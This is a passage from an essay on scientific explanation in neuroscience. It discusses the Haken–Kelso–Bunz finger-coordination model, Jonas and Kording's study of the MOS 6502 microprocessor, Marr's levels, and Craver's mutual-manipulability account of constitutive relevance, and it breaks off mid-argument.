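Scott Kelso reported the effect in 1981. In *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination*, Kelso (2021) recalled that the idea came from ponies, which change abruptly from a trot to a gallop. Zaal, Bingham and Schmidt (2000) noted that experimenters tell participants not to resist the urge to switch, so the effect describes how people move their fingers when they aren't trying to prevent the switch.

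### The Haken–Kelso–Bunz equation

Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A theoretical model of phase transitions in human hand movements*, described both fingers with a single quantity, the relative phase φ. This is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when the fingers match and π, or 180 degrees, when they are opposed. The model is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive numbers and the ratio b/a falls as the pace rises. The first term pushes φ towards 0 from almost anywhere. The second pushes it towards 0 or π, whichever is nearer. The opposed pattern therefore lasts only while the second term is strong enough to hold it against the first.

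To find out how strong that is, suppose the fingers are slightly out of opposition, so that φ = π + ε, where ε is small. Then sin φ = −sin ε, which is about −ε, and sin 2φ = sin 2ε, which is about 2ε. Substituting these gives

dε/dt ≈ aε − 4bε = (a − 4b)ε

The error shrinks if a − 4b is negative, which means b/a is greater than 1/4, and grows if b/a is less than 1/4.

*Dynamics governs switching among patterns of coordination in biological movement* (Kelso, Scholz and Schoner, 1988) gives a = 1 and b = 0.5 per second as typical values for slow movement. The ratio b/a is then 0.5 and a − 4b is −1, so an error of 10 degrees shrinks to about 3.7 degrees in a second. If b drops to 0.1, the ratio is 0.1 and a − 4b is +0.6, so the same error grows to about 18 degrees in a second as the fingers move towards the other pattern.

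The same calculation near φ = 0 gives dφ/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)φ, which shrinks errors whatever the values of a and b. The matched pattern is therefore stable at every speed, so the fingers don't switch back when they slow down, even though the opposed pattern becomes stable again.

### Disturbing the fingers

So far the equation only reproduces the behaviour it was designed to reproduce. Fuchs and Kelso (2009) made this point themselves in *Movement Coordination*, and thought the model deserved to be taken seriously because of its predictions about what happens just before the switch.

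One of these concerns recovery time, the time an error takes to fall to 37 per cent of its initial size, which is 1/(4b − a). With a = 1, that is 1 second when b is 0.5, 5 seconds when b is 0.3, and 25 seconds when b is 0.26. Fingers nudged out of opposition should therefore take longer to recover as the pace approaches the switch. The random wobble in φ should also increase, because the same weak pull corrects it. If the random disturbances stay the same, the typical wobble should be a little more than twice as large when recovery takes five times as long.

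Kelso and several collaborators tested both predictions in the 1980s. They perturbed the movement at different paces and timed the recovery, and they measured how much φ varied without perturbation. Fuchs and Kelso reported close agreement with the model in both cases. Sometimes a large fluctuation in φ caused a switch slightly before the critical pace, as the model with added noise predicts.

These results count against the otherwise natural idea that the brain stores a program for each pattern and changes programs at a certain speed, as an automatic gearbox changes gear. That theory gives no reason to expect slow recovery or extra wobble before a switch. Someone could add both to the theory, but the equation implied them before anyone measured them.

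Kelso and colleagues also asked four people to switch deliberately when they heard a tone. To model this, they kept a and b at their earlier values and added a term that pulls φ towards the intended pattern. Because they chose the strength of this term to give switching times of roughly the right length, the difference between the two directions is a better test of the model than the times themselves. In the model, switching took an average of 0.41 seconds from opposed to matched and 0.85 seconds in the reverse direction. The participants also took about twice as long in the harder direction.

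Pairing an arm with a leg is a different sort of perturbation. The two have different natural rhythms, which the model represents by adding a constant to the right-hand side of the equation. With this constant, the limbs should drift further out of exact opposition as the pace rises, and when they switch, one particular limb should usually get ahead. Fuchs and Kelso reported that experiments confirmed this as well. The model also works for two people who watch each other move.

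### Predictivism and the mapping rule

Some philosophers think that success of this kind is all an explanation needs. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes two versions. In 2008 Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein wrote that models that accurately describe the observed phenomena and predict what would have happened in different circumstances are "sufficient as explanations". In 2011 Nigel Stepp, Chemero and Michael Turvey wrote that dynamical explanations show that a phenomenon could have been predicted from local conditions and a law-like principle. David Kaplan and Carl Craver call this position predictivism.

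Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, rejected the view that predicting a phenomenon is enough to explain it. Their argument, which Nolen (2013) sets out in detail in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation*, relies on the barometer and flagpole examples and on the observation that irrelevant details spoil an explanation but not a prediction. Nolen thought the everyday examples were too unlike scientific models to settle much.

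The barometer is a good objection to the 2011 version of predictivism, which is close to Hempel's theory, but a weaker objection to the 2008 version. If "had circumstances been different" covers interventions, such as moving the barometer's needle or nudging a finger, the finger model meets Chemero and Silberstein's condition but the barometer doesn't.

Kaplan and Craver proposed a stricter test, the model-to-mechanism mapping rule. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. The dependencies between the variables must also correspond to causal relations between the components.

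The rule allows incomplete and idealised models. In a separate paper, Kaplan said it was enough for at least one variable to correspond to a part and at least one dependency to a causal relation. He and Craver did hold that a model that satisfies the rule becomes a better explanation as it gains relevant detail, but one could accept the rule without accepting that claim.

Kaplan and Craver argue that the finger equation fails even the permissive version because its variables describe the behaviour and not what produces it. φ stands for the pattern that needs explaining, and a model can't explain a pattern just by having a variable for it. This holds even if, as a defender might reply, φ is also an organisational feature because it relates two parts, the fingers.

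Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, described in practical terms what the equation leaves out. The equation works because moving fingers behave like two linked oscillators, but it doesn't show which systems behave like that. It can't be used to predict that cutting the nerve fibres between the two halves of a patient's brain would weaken the link between the fingers. It can give the consequences of a weaker link only after somebody has measured the new a and b.

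### One equation for each finger

The 1985 model also had a lower level, which philosophers mention less often. Haken, Kelso and Bunz wrote an equation for each finger, added a term linking the two, and derived the equation for φ from the result. As in real limbs, each modelled finger returns to its own rhythm after a disturbance, and its swing gets smaller as the pace rises. In the derivation, smaller swings mean a lower b/a. The lower level therefore explains why the ratio falls, which the equation for φ assumes.

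This version arguably passes Kaplan's permissive test, because two of its variables stand for the positions of real fingers and the linking term represents a real influence of one on the other. But the linking term is the weak point. Like the gating terms in the nerve model, it is included because it gives the right result. A term like a spring between the fingers doesn't produce the right equation for φ, and Fuchs and Kelso conceded that none of the several more complicated terms that do is very intuitive. The influence between the fingers must also run through the nervous system, by a route the model doesn't describe.

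Kaplan and Craver pointed out that even Kelso, the equation's author, went on to look for a mechanism. In the 1990s he worked with Viktor Jirsa and others on a model of the cortex as a continuous sheet, with areas that process the sound of the metronome, move the fingers and sense their movement. Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, replied that the cortical model isn't mechanistic either, because its parts affect one another so strongly that nobody can characterise them separately.

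That reply depends on a narrow definition of a mechanism as a set of separate parts with linear or nearly linear interactions. On the minimal definition, a motor area that drives a finger is a working part even if its behaviour depends on its neighbours. Lamb and Chemero have a better case under Woodward's modularity condition.

### Dynamical models that do describe parts

Zednik agreed that the finger equation explains, if at all, in the way Hempel described, but he objected to treating it as typical. He argued that differential equations are a language that people can use to describe a mechanism as easily as a law.

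One of Zednik's examples is a model by Esther Thelen and colleagues of a mistake that infants make between 7 and 12 months of age. An experimenter hides a toy several times at place A, and the infant finds it there. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches, but the infant still reaches for A. In the model, each possible target has a level of activation, and the infant reaches for a target when that level crosses a threshold. Three inputs raise or lower the levels: the layout of the task, the sight of the toy being hidden, and the memory of earlier reaches. Zednik counted these as the operations of a mechanism, though only a sketch of one, because Thelen's group had not yet located them in the brain.

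His other example, a simulation by Randall Beer, has no such gaps. Beer simulated a simple creature with 14 artificial neurons that moves sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It first scans back and forth. Nobody designed this behaviour, because an artificial evolutionary process set the creature's connections. Beer explained the scanning by dividing the system into the creature, whose neurons turn what it senses into movement, and its surroundings, where its movement changes what it senses next. He then explained the creature's half of this loop at a lower level, by showing how four of the neurons together produce it.

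These examples show that using differential equations doesn't determine whether a model is mechanistic. But they don't support calling the finger equation mechanistic, because it lacks what makes the examples mechanistic.

van Eck (2018), in *Rethinking the explanatory power of dynamical models in cognitive science*, took the infant model to support nearly the opposite conclusion. Much of what it gets right concerns the surroundings. The mistake is less likely if the two hiding places look different, and it disappears if the infant can reach with little or no delay. These conditions aren't parts of any mechanism in the infant, so van Eck classed the model as non-mechanistic. It still explains, on this account, because it identifies a cause, the memory of earlier reaches, and the conditions under which that cause makes a difference.

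van Eck agreed with Kaplan and Craver that prediction alone isn't enough, and thought that evidence about mechanisms matters, but only as evidence. If we know that something in the brain stores past reaches, we have more reason to believe that memory causes the mistake. This reverses a familiar arrangement. Instead of the parts being the explanation and perturbation experiments the evidence for it, the answers to what-if questions are the explanation and the parts are the evidence.

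We can also read the finger model as describing causal relationships, as Pence thought the gating terms in the nerve model do. Pace is a cause of the switch in Woodward's sense, because an experimenter can change the pattern by setting the pace with a metronome. The ratio b/a describes how stable the opposed pattern is at each pace.

Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, defended such models on different grounds. He thought that neither successful prediction nor support for what-if claims makes a model explanatory, but that a model without a mechanism can still give people understanding. He used a different model as his example, but the finger equation also illustrates the idea. φ can be pictured as the position of a ball in a landscape with a deep valley at 0 and a shallower one at π. As the pace rises, the shallow valley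 flattens out. One can see without calculating that a ball in it will wobble more, return more slowly after a push and finally roll away, and that it won't climb back when the valley reappears. If understanding is the ability to work out such consequences, this picture provides some understanding.

### What different mechanisms have in common

Ross challenged the mapping rule with an example from nerve cells. When an experimenter gradually increases a steady current, some neurons start firing very slowly and speed up smoothly. Hodgkin identified this type in crabs in 1948, and it includes most neurons in the mammalian cortex. The molecules in these neurons vary enormously, which raises the question of why the cells behave alike. There are over a hundred kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen kinds of channel.

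In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that any model of a neuron which begins to fire through the same type of mathematical transition can be reduced to a single equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)r

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, θ′ is how fast that position changes, and r is the input, measured from the threshold. θ comes to rest if r is negative and cycles continuously if r is positive, with one spike per cycle. Each cycle takes π/√r, so quadrupling the input doubles the firing rate, and an input barely above the threshold makes the neuron fire very slowly, as Hodgkin observed.

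Neither variable stands for a channel or any other part, so the equation fails the mapping rule. Ross argued that it still helps to explain why the cells behave alike, and that a detailed model of one cell's channels could not, because other cells have different channels. She cautioned that the equation alone might only describe the cells. The explanation also needs the proof that models of very different cells all reduce to it.

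Kaplan and Craver had written that finding a similar pattern in other systems does nothing to explain the original one. They and Ross can both be right, because they are asking how a particular neuron fires, while Ross is asking why so many unlike neurons fire in the same way. The mapping rule is plausible for the first question. Even for the second, the proof has to start from models of individual neurons, and if those models were wrong about the cells, we would learn nothing about the cells from the proof.

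The finger equation meets only part of what Ross requires. It does describe unlike systems, and two people who watch each other share no nerves, so the cases can't all depend on a particular pathway in the brain. The resemblance also has a mathematical reason. If two limbs are alike, it doesn't matter which we call the first, and a phase of 360 degrees is the same as a phase of 0. An equation for φ alone that is consistent with both facts can contain only sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and so on, and the finger equation consists of the first two. But this argument doesn't explain why a and b are positive or why b/a falls as the pace rises, both of which could have been otherwise.

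### What the equation leaves unexplained

Whether the model explains depends on the question, as it did for the nerve impulse. The fingers wobble before they switch, and don't switch back, because the opposed pattern gradually loses its stability and the matched pattern never does. That seems to be a real explanation, since it holds up when experimenters intervene, it rules out the gearbox, and a list of brain areas would not improve it much. The equation also predicts the effect of one hand on the other, but it doesn't explain how that effect comes about, because a and b are only names for its size.

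Brain stimulation shows the limits of what the model can predict. Kelso's *Multistability and metastability* (2012) describes an experiment in which Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues used magnetic pulses over the premotor and supplementary motor areas to make people switch from one pattern to the other. Kelso counted this as a success for the model, and he was partly right, since the model predicts that a perturbation can dislodge a weakly stable pattern. But nobody could have worked out from the equation where to apply the pulses.

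Researchers who have particular brain areas in mind have not found prediction easy either. In *Beta rhythmicity in human motor cortex reflects neural population coupling* (2022), repeated pulses over the supplementary motor area prevented opposed tapping from becoming steadier. In *Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation over Right PMd Does Not Affect the Stability*, Denyer, Rajendran and colleagues (2026) tested a different area, the right dorsal premotor cortex, because single pulses there had caused involuntary switches in earlier experiments. They expected 20 minutes of repeated pulses to make tapping less steady, but detected no effect in 28 people. However, they did not directly measure whether the pulses had changed activity in the area, and their experiment could have missed a small effect.

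Denyer and colleagues still describe the brain's control of these movements as an open question, more than forty years after an equation first predicted the movements correctly. Nobody in the philosophical dispute claims that the equation shows how the brain controls them, not even those who think it explains the switch. So a person can predict the effects of many perturbations without a mechanistic understanding of the system. This case can't show whether a person can have that understanding without being able to make the predictions, because nobody yet knows the mechanism.

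## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip because engineers know exactly how a chip works, whereas nobody yet knows the mechanism behind, for example, coordinated finger movement. They damaged the chip, recorded from it and analysed the recordings as if it were a brain, then compared their findings with what engineers already knew. Their simulator could show the effect of damaging any part, but they judged that their results fell well short of understanding the chip.

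Jonas described the problem that led to the project in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Neuroscientists need the right data to tell whether a method of analysis is useful, but they need a method they trust to tell whether the data are useful. With a chip, they can check the method's results against how the chip is known to work.

### The chip and its simulator

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical version ran the Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, which are switches with three terminals. The voltage on one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two.

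A group called Visual6502 had removed the microprocessor's casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how all the transistors were connected. Engineers call the resulting wiring diagram a netlist. The equivalent for a brain is a connectome, which many neuroscientists hope to have one day. The group used the netlist to write a simulator that calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run commercial video games.

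Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of the chip and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each behaviour was a game starting up.

Engineers describe the chip as a machine that repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which each store eight binary digits. The decoder then switches on the arithmetic logic unit, the part of the chip that does sums. This unit contains an adder made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates with a few transistors each. Jonas and Kording hoped that the methods of neuroscience would guide them towards this description.

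### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511 transistors, one more than the chip has. The 1,565 transistors in the first row aren't necessarily useless, since a game that drew one frame and then crashed would have passed. Forcing the transistors off might also have given different numbers.

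The 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game are the easiest to misinterpret. Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, which any program can use. But a neuroscientist who found that losing a certain neuron abolished one behaviour might conclude that the neuron was specialised for it. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that the chip has transistors specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

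A simple adder shows how the mistake can arise. It adds binary numbers from right to left and carries, as people do on paper. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), it starts with the right-hand column, where 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The middle column is 1 + 0 plus the carried 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again. The left-hand column is 0 + 0 plus the carried 1, so it writes 1. The result is 100, or 4.

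Suppose the wire carrying the 1 out of the right-hand column is stuck at 0. The right-hand column still gives 0, but the middle column is now 1 + 0, so it gives 1 and carries nothing. The left-hand column gives 0. The adder therefore outputs 010, which is 2, for 3 + 1.

Anyone who knows how the adder is organised can see this without simulating a transistor. They can also see that the answer will be 2 too small whenever both numbers are odd, and correct otherwise, because only two odd numbers produce a carry in the lowest column. For example, 5 + 3 will give 6, but 5 + 2 will still give 7.

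If a broken transistor stops the chip from carrying a 1 when it adds two odd numbers, a game that does this addition while starting up might fail, and a game that doesn't will start normally. If *Donkey Kong* were the only one of the three games to do it, the transistor would look like a *Donkey Kong* transistor, even though its job would be to carry a 1 in any game. A programmer could make it look like a *Space Invaders* transistor by rewriting a few lines of the two games, without changing the chip.

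### Analysing the chip without damaging it

The other analyses used the wiring diagram or recordings of the undamaged chip. Several gave results that looked very like results from brains.

Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. But they knew that the five transistors they displayed had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they found rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only by-products of the computation.

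Other methods found real features of the chip, but these fall far short of explaining how it carries out an instruction. An algorithm that groups cells by their connections separated transistors that store a value from transistors that mostly invert one, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory.

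Granger causality tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal's future. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of sums. But for *Pitfall* it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

### What a perfect simulator leaves out

The simulator itself meets Woodward's four conditions for a model of a mechanism, because an experimenter can change one transistor, leave the rules for the others unchanged, and see the effect on the whole chip. If explanations must predict behaviour under perturbation, the netlist and the switching rules meet that requirement.

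Someone could use the simulator to predict the effect of any lesion correctly and still understand very little about the chip. They would only need to enter a transistor's number and see whether the game started, which they could do for years without learning that the chip has registers, an adder or instructions.

As with the finger equation, correct predictions aren't enough for understanding, though they may still be necessary for it. The simulator also suggests that any requirement that people predict a system's behaviour should concern what they can work out for themselves, not what they can look up. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) quotes Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli's question of whether we can say anything about the behaviour of artificial neural networks without simulating them in detail. We can for the faulty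 adder. The rule that its answer is two too small whenever both numbers are odd covers a quarter of all possible sums, whereas a simulator gives one sum at a time.

Running more simulations is a poor substitute for such generalisations. The Transmitter's *Trading places* notes that the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with its number of parts. An experimenter could damage any one of the chip's 3,510 transistors, or any of about 6.2 million pairs. Just 30 transistors can fail in more than a billion combinations.

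On the other hand, an engineer who understands the 6502 very well probably couldn't name the 186 transistors whose removal stops exactly one of the three games. Naming them requires details of the circuit and the games that hardly anyone could keep in mind. It would be odd to conclude that the engineer doesn't understand the chip. So if understanding requires prediction under perturbation, it must require only some predictions, most plausibly those that follow from how the parts are organised.

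### Fixing a radio

Jonas and Kording were inspired by Lazebnik's 2002 essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* In it, Lazebnik imagined biologists studying radios by obtaining many identical ones, shooting them at close range with metal particles, and noting which damaged parts go with which faults. He thought biologists studied cells this way, and proposed instead to test their understanding by whether they could fix a broken radio.

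To predict a system's behaviour, we work out the result of a change, whereas to repair it, we start from a bad result and look for a change that will correct it. If an adder gives answers that are 2 too small for pairs of odd numbers, someone who knows how adders work will immediately suspect the first carry. Someone who has only a simulator can damage each simulated transistor in turn until the same fault appears, but this is hardly practical when several transistors are broken.

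Repair can also be too easy a test of understanding. In Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer in various places. The ones that don't display video properly all have damage to the video card. Knowing this, she could probably fix them by fitting new cards, but she wouldn't know how a video card produces a picture.

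Gurushankar and Grover turned Lazebnik's idea into a formal definition that excludes such shortcuts. Under their definition, someone has reverse-engineered a system only if they can find the smallest set of interventions that would make it respond to its inputs in some desired way, so replacing the whole system doesn't count. They must also do this with limited memory, which prevents them from storing a complete simulation and searching through it. They therefore need a short summary of the system that still shows where to intervene.

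This definition makes prediction under perturbation part of understanding, and it is very demanding. Gurushankar and Grover used Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that limits what a general procedure can determine about programs, to prove that no single procedure can meet the definition for every possible system. Their proof doesn't rule out meeting it for a particular system, and they gave several small examples where this is possible.

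### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr had foreseen the difficulty with chips decades earlier. In "The Philosophy and the Approach", a chapter of *Vision* (1982), he wrote that someone who recorded from single elements of a computer would be unlikely to discover what any of them was doing. In a later chapter, he called it useless to try to understand the fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation, in terms of the transistors of the computer running it.

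Marr thought that a full understanding of anything that processes information has three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example. An earlier version of this scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), had four levels.

1. The computational level is what the device does and why. A cash register adds, because addition fits what we expect of a bill. For example, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, and returning an item should cancel its price.
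2. The algorithmic level is how it represents numbers and what steps it follows. It might use ordinary decimal digits and add them from right to left, carrying where necessary.
3. The implementation level is the physical device that carries out these steps, such as wheels or transistors.

We can make different predictions from each level. We can use the first to predict that ringing up the goods in a different order won't change the bill, whatever the machine is made of. We can use the second to predict what happens if the machine stops carrying digits. We need the third to predict which broken part would stop it carrying them.

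Marr used failures mainly as evidence about the second level, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways under stress. If a machine that looked up sums in a stored table lost one entry, it would get one sum wrong, whereas the adder with the stuck carry gets a quarter of them wrong in a regular pattern. Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first theory of how the brain matches the two eyes' images mainly because of experiments on human perception.

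The reason a device does what it does is harder to connect with perturbation. Someone could predict the effect of every fault in a cash register without knowing why shops want it to add rather than multiply. In Marr's view, they would not fully understand it. He also complained that artificial intelligence researchers had treated a working program as a theory of the task it performed, even when the only way to find out how it would handle a case was to run it. Someone who has only the chip simulator is in the same position, because they must run it to find out what the chip would do.

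Marr thought the levels were only loosely related. Poggio later argued that it was time to re-emphasise the connections between them, and the adder supports his view. To work out how a broken transistor leads to a wrong sum, we have to know which wire the transistor controls and what that wire does when the circuit adds. Pillow (2024) raised a different objection, that starting with a theory of the task has not generally led to progress on the brain's difficult problems. It has worked for some simpler ones, such as how animals locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears.

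### Objections to the study

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some audience members said they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

One complaint is that starting a video game is a poor choice of behaviour to study, because it involves so many operations at once. Jonas and Kording largely agreed, writing that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetical operation. But they replied that neuroscientists have the same problem, since it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one function of the brain. That is a fair warning, but the study doesn't show that lesions would be uninformative under better conditions. An experimenter could learn a good deal from a lesion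 that spoiled only the sums of two odd numbers.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected that chips are too unlike brains, which evolved, vary in their responses, and have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording answered that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and the experimenter can reach every part. Lesions in a brain are harder to interpret because spare circuits may compensate for the damage.

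Sejnowski also pointed out that a chip can run any number of programs, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". This objection is harder to answer, because the idea of a *Donkey Kong* transistor is absurd partly because the game isn't built into the chip. A brain has no separate program to load, so some neurons may be specialised for one behaviour. The objection limits what we can infer about brains from the 186 transistors, but it doesn't affect the argument about the simulator.

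The standard of success is also open to objection. Gurushankar and Grover observed that Jonas and Kording took it from computer architecture, so a method succeeded if it led towards registers and adders. Designers think in those terms, but an evolved brain may have no such tidy description. Jonas and Kording defended the standard as practical, because knowing what a satisfying answer looks like makes it easy to judge how much a method has taught us. They accepted that if the brain isn't simple, guessing models and testing them may never lead to the right one. Registers and adders are more than designers' labels, though, because the prediction about odd numbers is true of the faulty adder whoever designed it, and is hard to state without mentioning columns and carries.

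### Better methods

In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), Wang and Kording applied a more powerful method to the same simulator. They perturbed each transistor with a distinct pattern of activity and recorded which others changed within half a tick of the chip's clock. In one stretch of a recording, only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs showed an effect. They then trained a neural network to recognise such pairs from recordings of the undisturbed chip, using half of the transistors for training and the other half for testing. It did better than Granger causality and several other standard methods. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) now lists the simulator among the datasets for testing such methods, a use Jonas and Kording had recommended. But the network only identifies which transistors affect which, so researchers would still have to find the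 registers and adders.

Engineers who reverse-engineer chips recover adders and registers from netlists. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) therefore makes too strong a general claim when it concludes that a complete wiring diagram shows which parts can influence each other but not what the system computes. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of chip reverse engineering, adders contain recognisable patterns of gates, and registers that hold a machine's state often form loops, because the next state depends on the current one. Once engineers have guessed what a group of gates does, they can prove mathematically whether it is equivalent to, say, an adder.

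In one test in *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023), a program that searches for carry chains found the arithmetic logic unit of a simple eight-bit microprocessor. But across a range of designs, it could match only 29 per cent of the modules it found to a known operation. *SoK* describes the later step of working out what algorithm the modules carry out as largely unexplored and still dependent on experts working by hand.

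These engineers succeed where the neuroscientific methods failed, largely because they know what to look for. Jonas and Kording likewise said that they could have searched for adders in their own study if they had known the chip contained them.

Simulation can be very useful to people with that kind of knowledge. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023), engineers analysed the netlist of a chip from an iPhone and identified parts that handle whole numbers, but couldn't untangle the logic controlling those parts. They ran a simulation with signals recorded from the working chip and followed the data from part to part, which helped them work out the algorithm.

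## Spatial memory and the hippocampus

A rat that has swum to a hidden platform a few times can find it again from a new starting point. Craver used this ability as one of his main examples of how neuroscientists work out which parts of a brain produce a behaviour. They have much less to go on than engineers analysing a chip, who have its wiring diagram and a good idea of what to look for. While the rat swims, its heart, muscles and stomach are active as well as millions of its neurons. To identify which parts belong to the mechanism, Craver proposed a perturbation test. A part belongs if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. If that is what belonging to a mechanism means, anyone who knows which parts belong already knows something about what would happen under some perturbations.

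### From the pool to the receptor

The usual test of spatial memory is the Morris water maze, a round pool of cloudy water with a platform just below the surface. A rat in the pool can't see the platform, so it has to learn the location from landmarks around the room. Craver explains this at several levels. The rat finds its way because its hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each half of the brain, forms something like a map of the surroundings. The map forms because synapses, the connections between neurons, become stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together. They become stronger because of NMDA receptors, channels in the receiving neuron's membrane that open only if the sending neuron has released its chemical signal and the receiving neuron is already active. The open channels let in calcium, which starts the strengthening.

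Philosophers call a part constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it contributes to how the underlying mechanism works. Neuroscientists use three kinds of experiment to look for such parts.

Researchers can block one part of a system and watch how its behaviour changes. In 1986 Richard Morris and colleagues infused rats' brains with AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, and trained the rats to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. They then removed the platform to see where the rats would search. Untreated rats concentrated on the quarter of the pool where it had been. Rats given AP5 did so much less, although they could still learn to tell two objects apart by sight. The drug also prevented synapses in the hippocampus from strengthening.

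Researchers can also stimulate part of a system. Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. In 2020 Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues trained mice to run through a virtual corridor and lick a spout at a certain point for a reward. Using a microscope, they found place cells that fired near the reward, then used light to make a few of these cells fire elsewhere in the corridor. The mice licked more there, as if they had reached the reward.

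Researchers can also give an animal a task and record from its hippocampus. In 1987 John O'Keefe and Andrew Speakman put rats in a cross-shaped maze surrounded by curtains, where a few objects indicated which arm held the food. When the experimenters rotated the objects together between trials, the places where many of the cells fired rotated with them. On some trials they removed the objects before letting the rat choose an arm, and the cells mostly kept firing in the same places relative to where the objects had been.

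Each kind of experiment can mislead on its own. Weinberger (2017), in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation*, notes that activity in the hippocampus during a maze task could be a side effect of running, so researchers also need to stimulate or disable the hippocampus. In 1995 David Bannerman and colleagues found that blocking receptors with AP5 hardly impaired rats that had already learned to find a platform in a different pool. The receptors therefore matter for something a rat does when it learns its first water maze, but perhaps not for storing the platform's location.

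### Mutual manipulability

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver turned this experimental practice into an account of constitutive relevance, which he called mutual manipulability. Suppose we want to know whether what X does is relevant to what a system S does. According to Craver, it is enough to establish three things:

1. X is part of S.
2. Some intervention on what X does changes what S does (the bottom-up clause).
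3. Some intervention on what S does changes what X does (the top-down clause).

The hippocampus seems to qualify as a component of the mechanism for spatial navigation, because it is part of the rat, blocking its receptors impairs the rat's navigation, and making the rat navigate changes hippocampal activity.

The bottom-up and top-down clauses exclude different things that are not part of the mechanism. Blood flow in the brain increases when people do mental tasks, but Craver held that preventing the increase would not stop them from doing the tasks, so blood flow fails the bottom-up clause. Stopping people's hearts would stop them from completing words from their first few letters, but Craver thought that nobody could change people's heartbeat by changing how they complete the words, so the heart fails the top-down clause.

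The heart is harder to exclude in the water maze. Swimming makes a rat's heart beat faster, and a rat whose heart stops won't find the platform, so the heart appears to satisfy all three clauses. We could reply that the phenomenon is remembering where the platform is, which needn't affect the heart. That may be right, but then our choice of phenomenon decides much of what the test was meant to decide.

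Craver presented the three clauses as sufficient for constitutive relevance but not necessary, because some real parts fail them. Craver, Glennan and Povich give two examples in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one usually makes no difference, and a working kidney can therefore fail the bottom-up clause. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. Pedalling can't drive the bicycle without the bracket but doesn't change it, so the bracket fails the top-down clause. Craver, Glennan and Povich think that every known mechanism depends on stable structures like this.

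Craver also held that a part is irrelevant if it fails both clauses. The test doesn't settle whether a part that passes only one is relevant. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that Craver didn't keep to this, because he excluded blood flow, which fails only the bottom-up clause. They argue that he also needed a necessary condition for relevance, because he judged explanations by whether they include all the working parts and nothing else. They are right about the blood flow. But if Craver had made both clauses necessary, neither kidney in a person with two healthy ones would have counted as a working part.

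### Why nobody can change only the whole

Baumgartner and Gebharter raise a more basic objection in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*. They argue that nothing could satisfy the top-down clause, because Woodward's definition of an intervention requires something impossible here, namely a change to a whole that affects one of its parts only through the whole.

Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when somebody touches it. Potassium leaves certain cells, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. The top-down clause requires a way of changing the folding that affects these cells only through the folding. The argument that there is no such way goes as follows:

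1. The folding can't change unless some of the activities that make it up also change.
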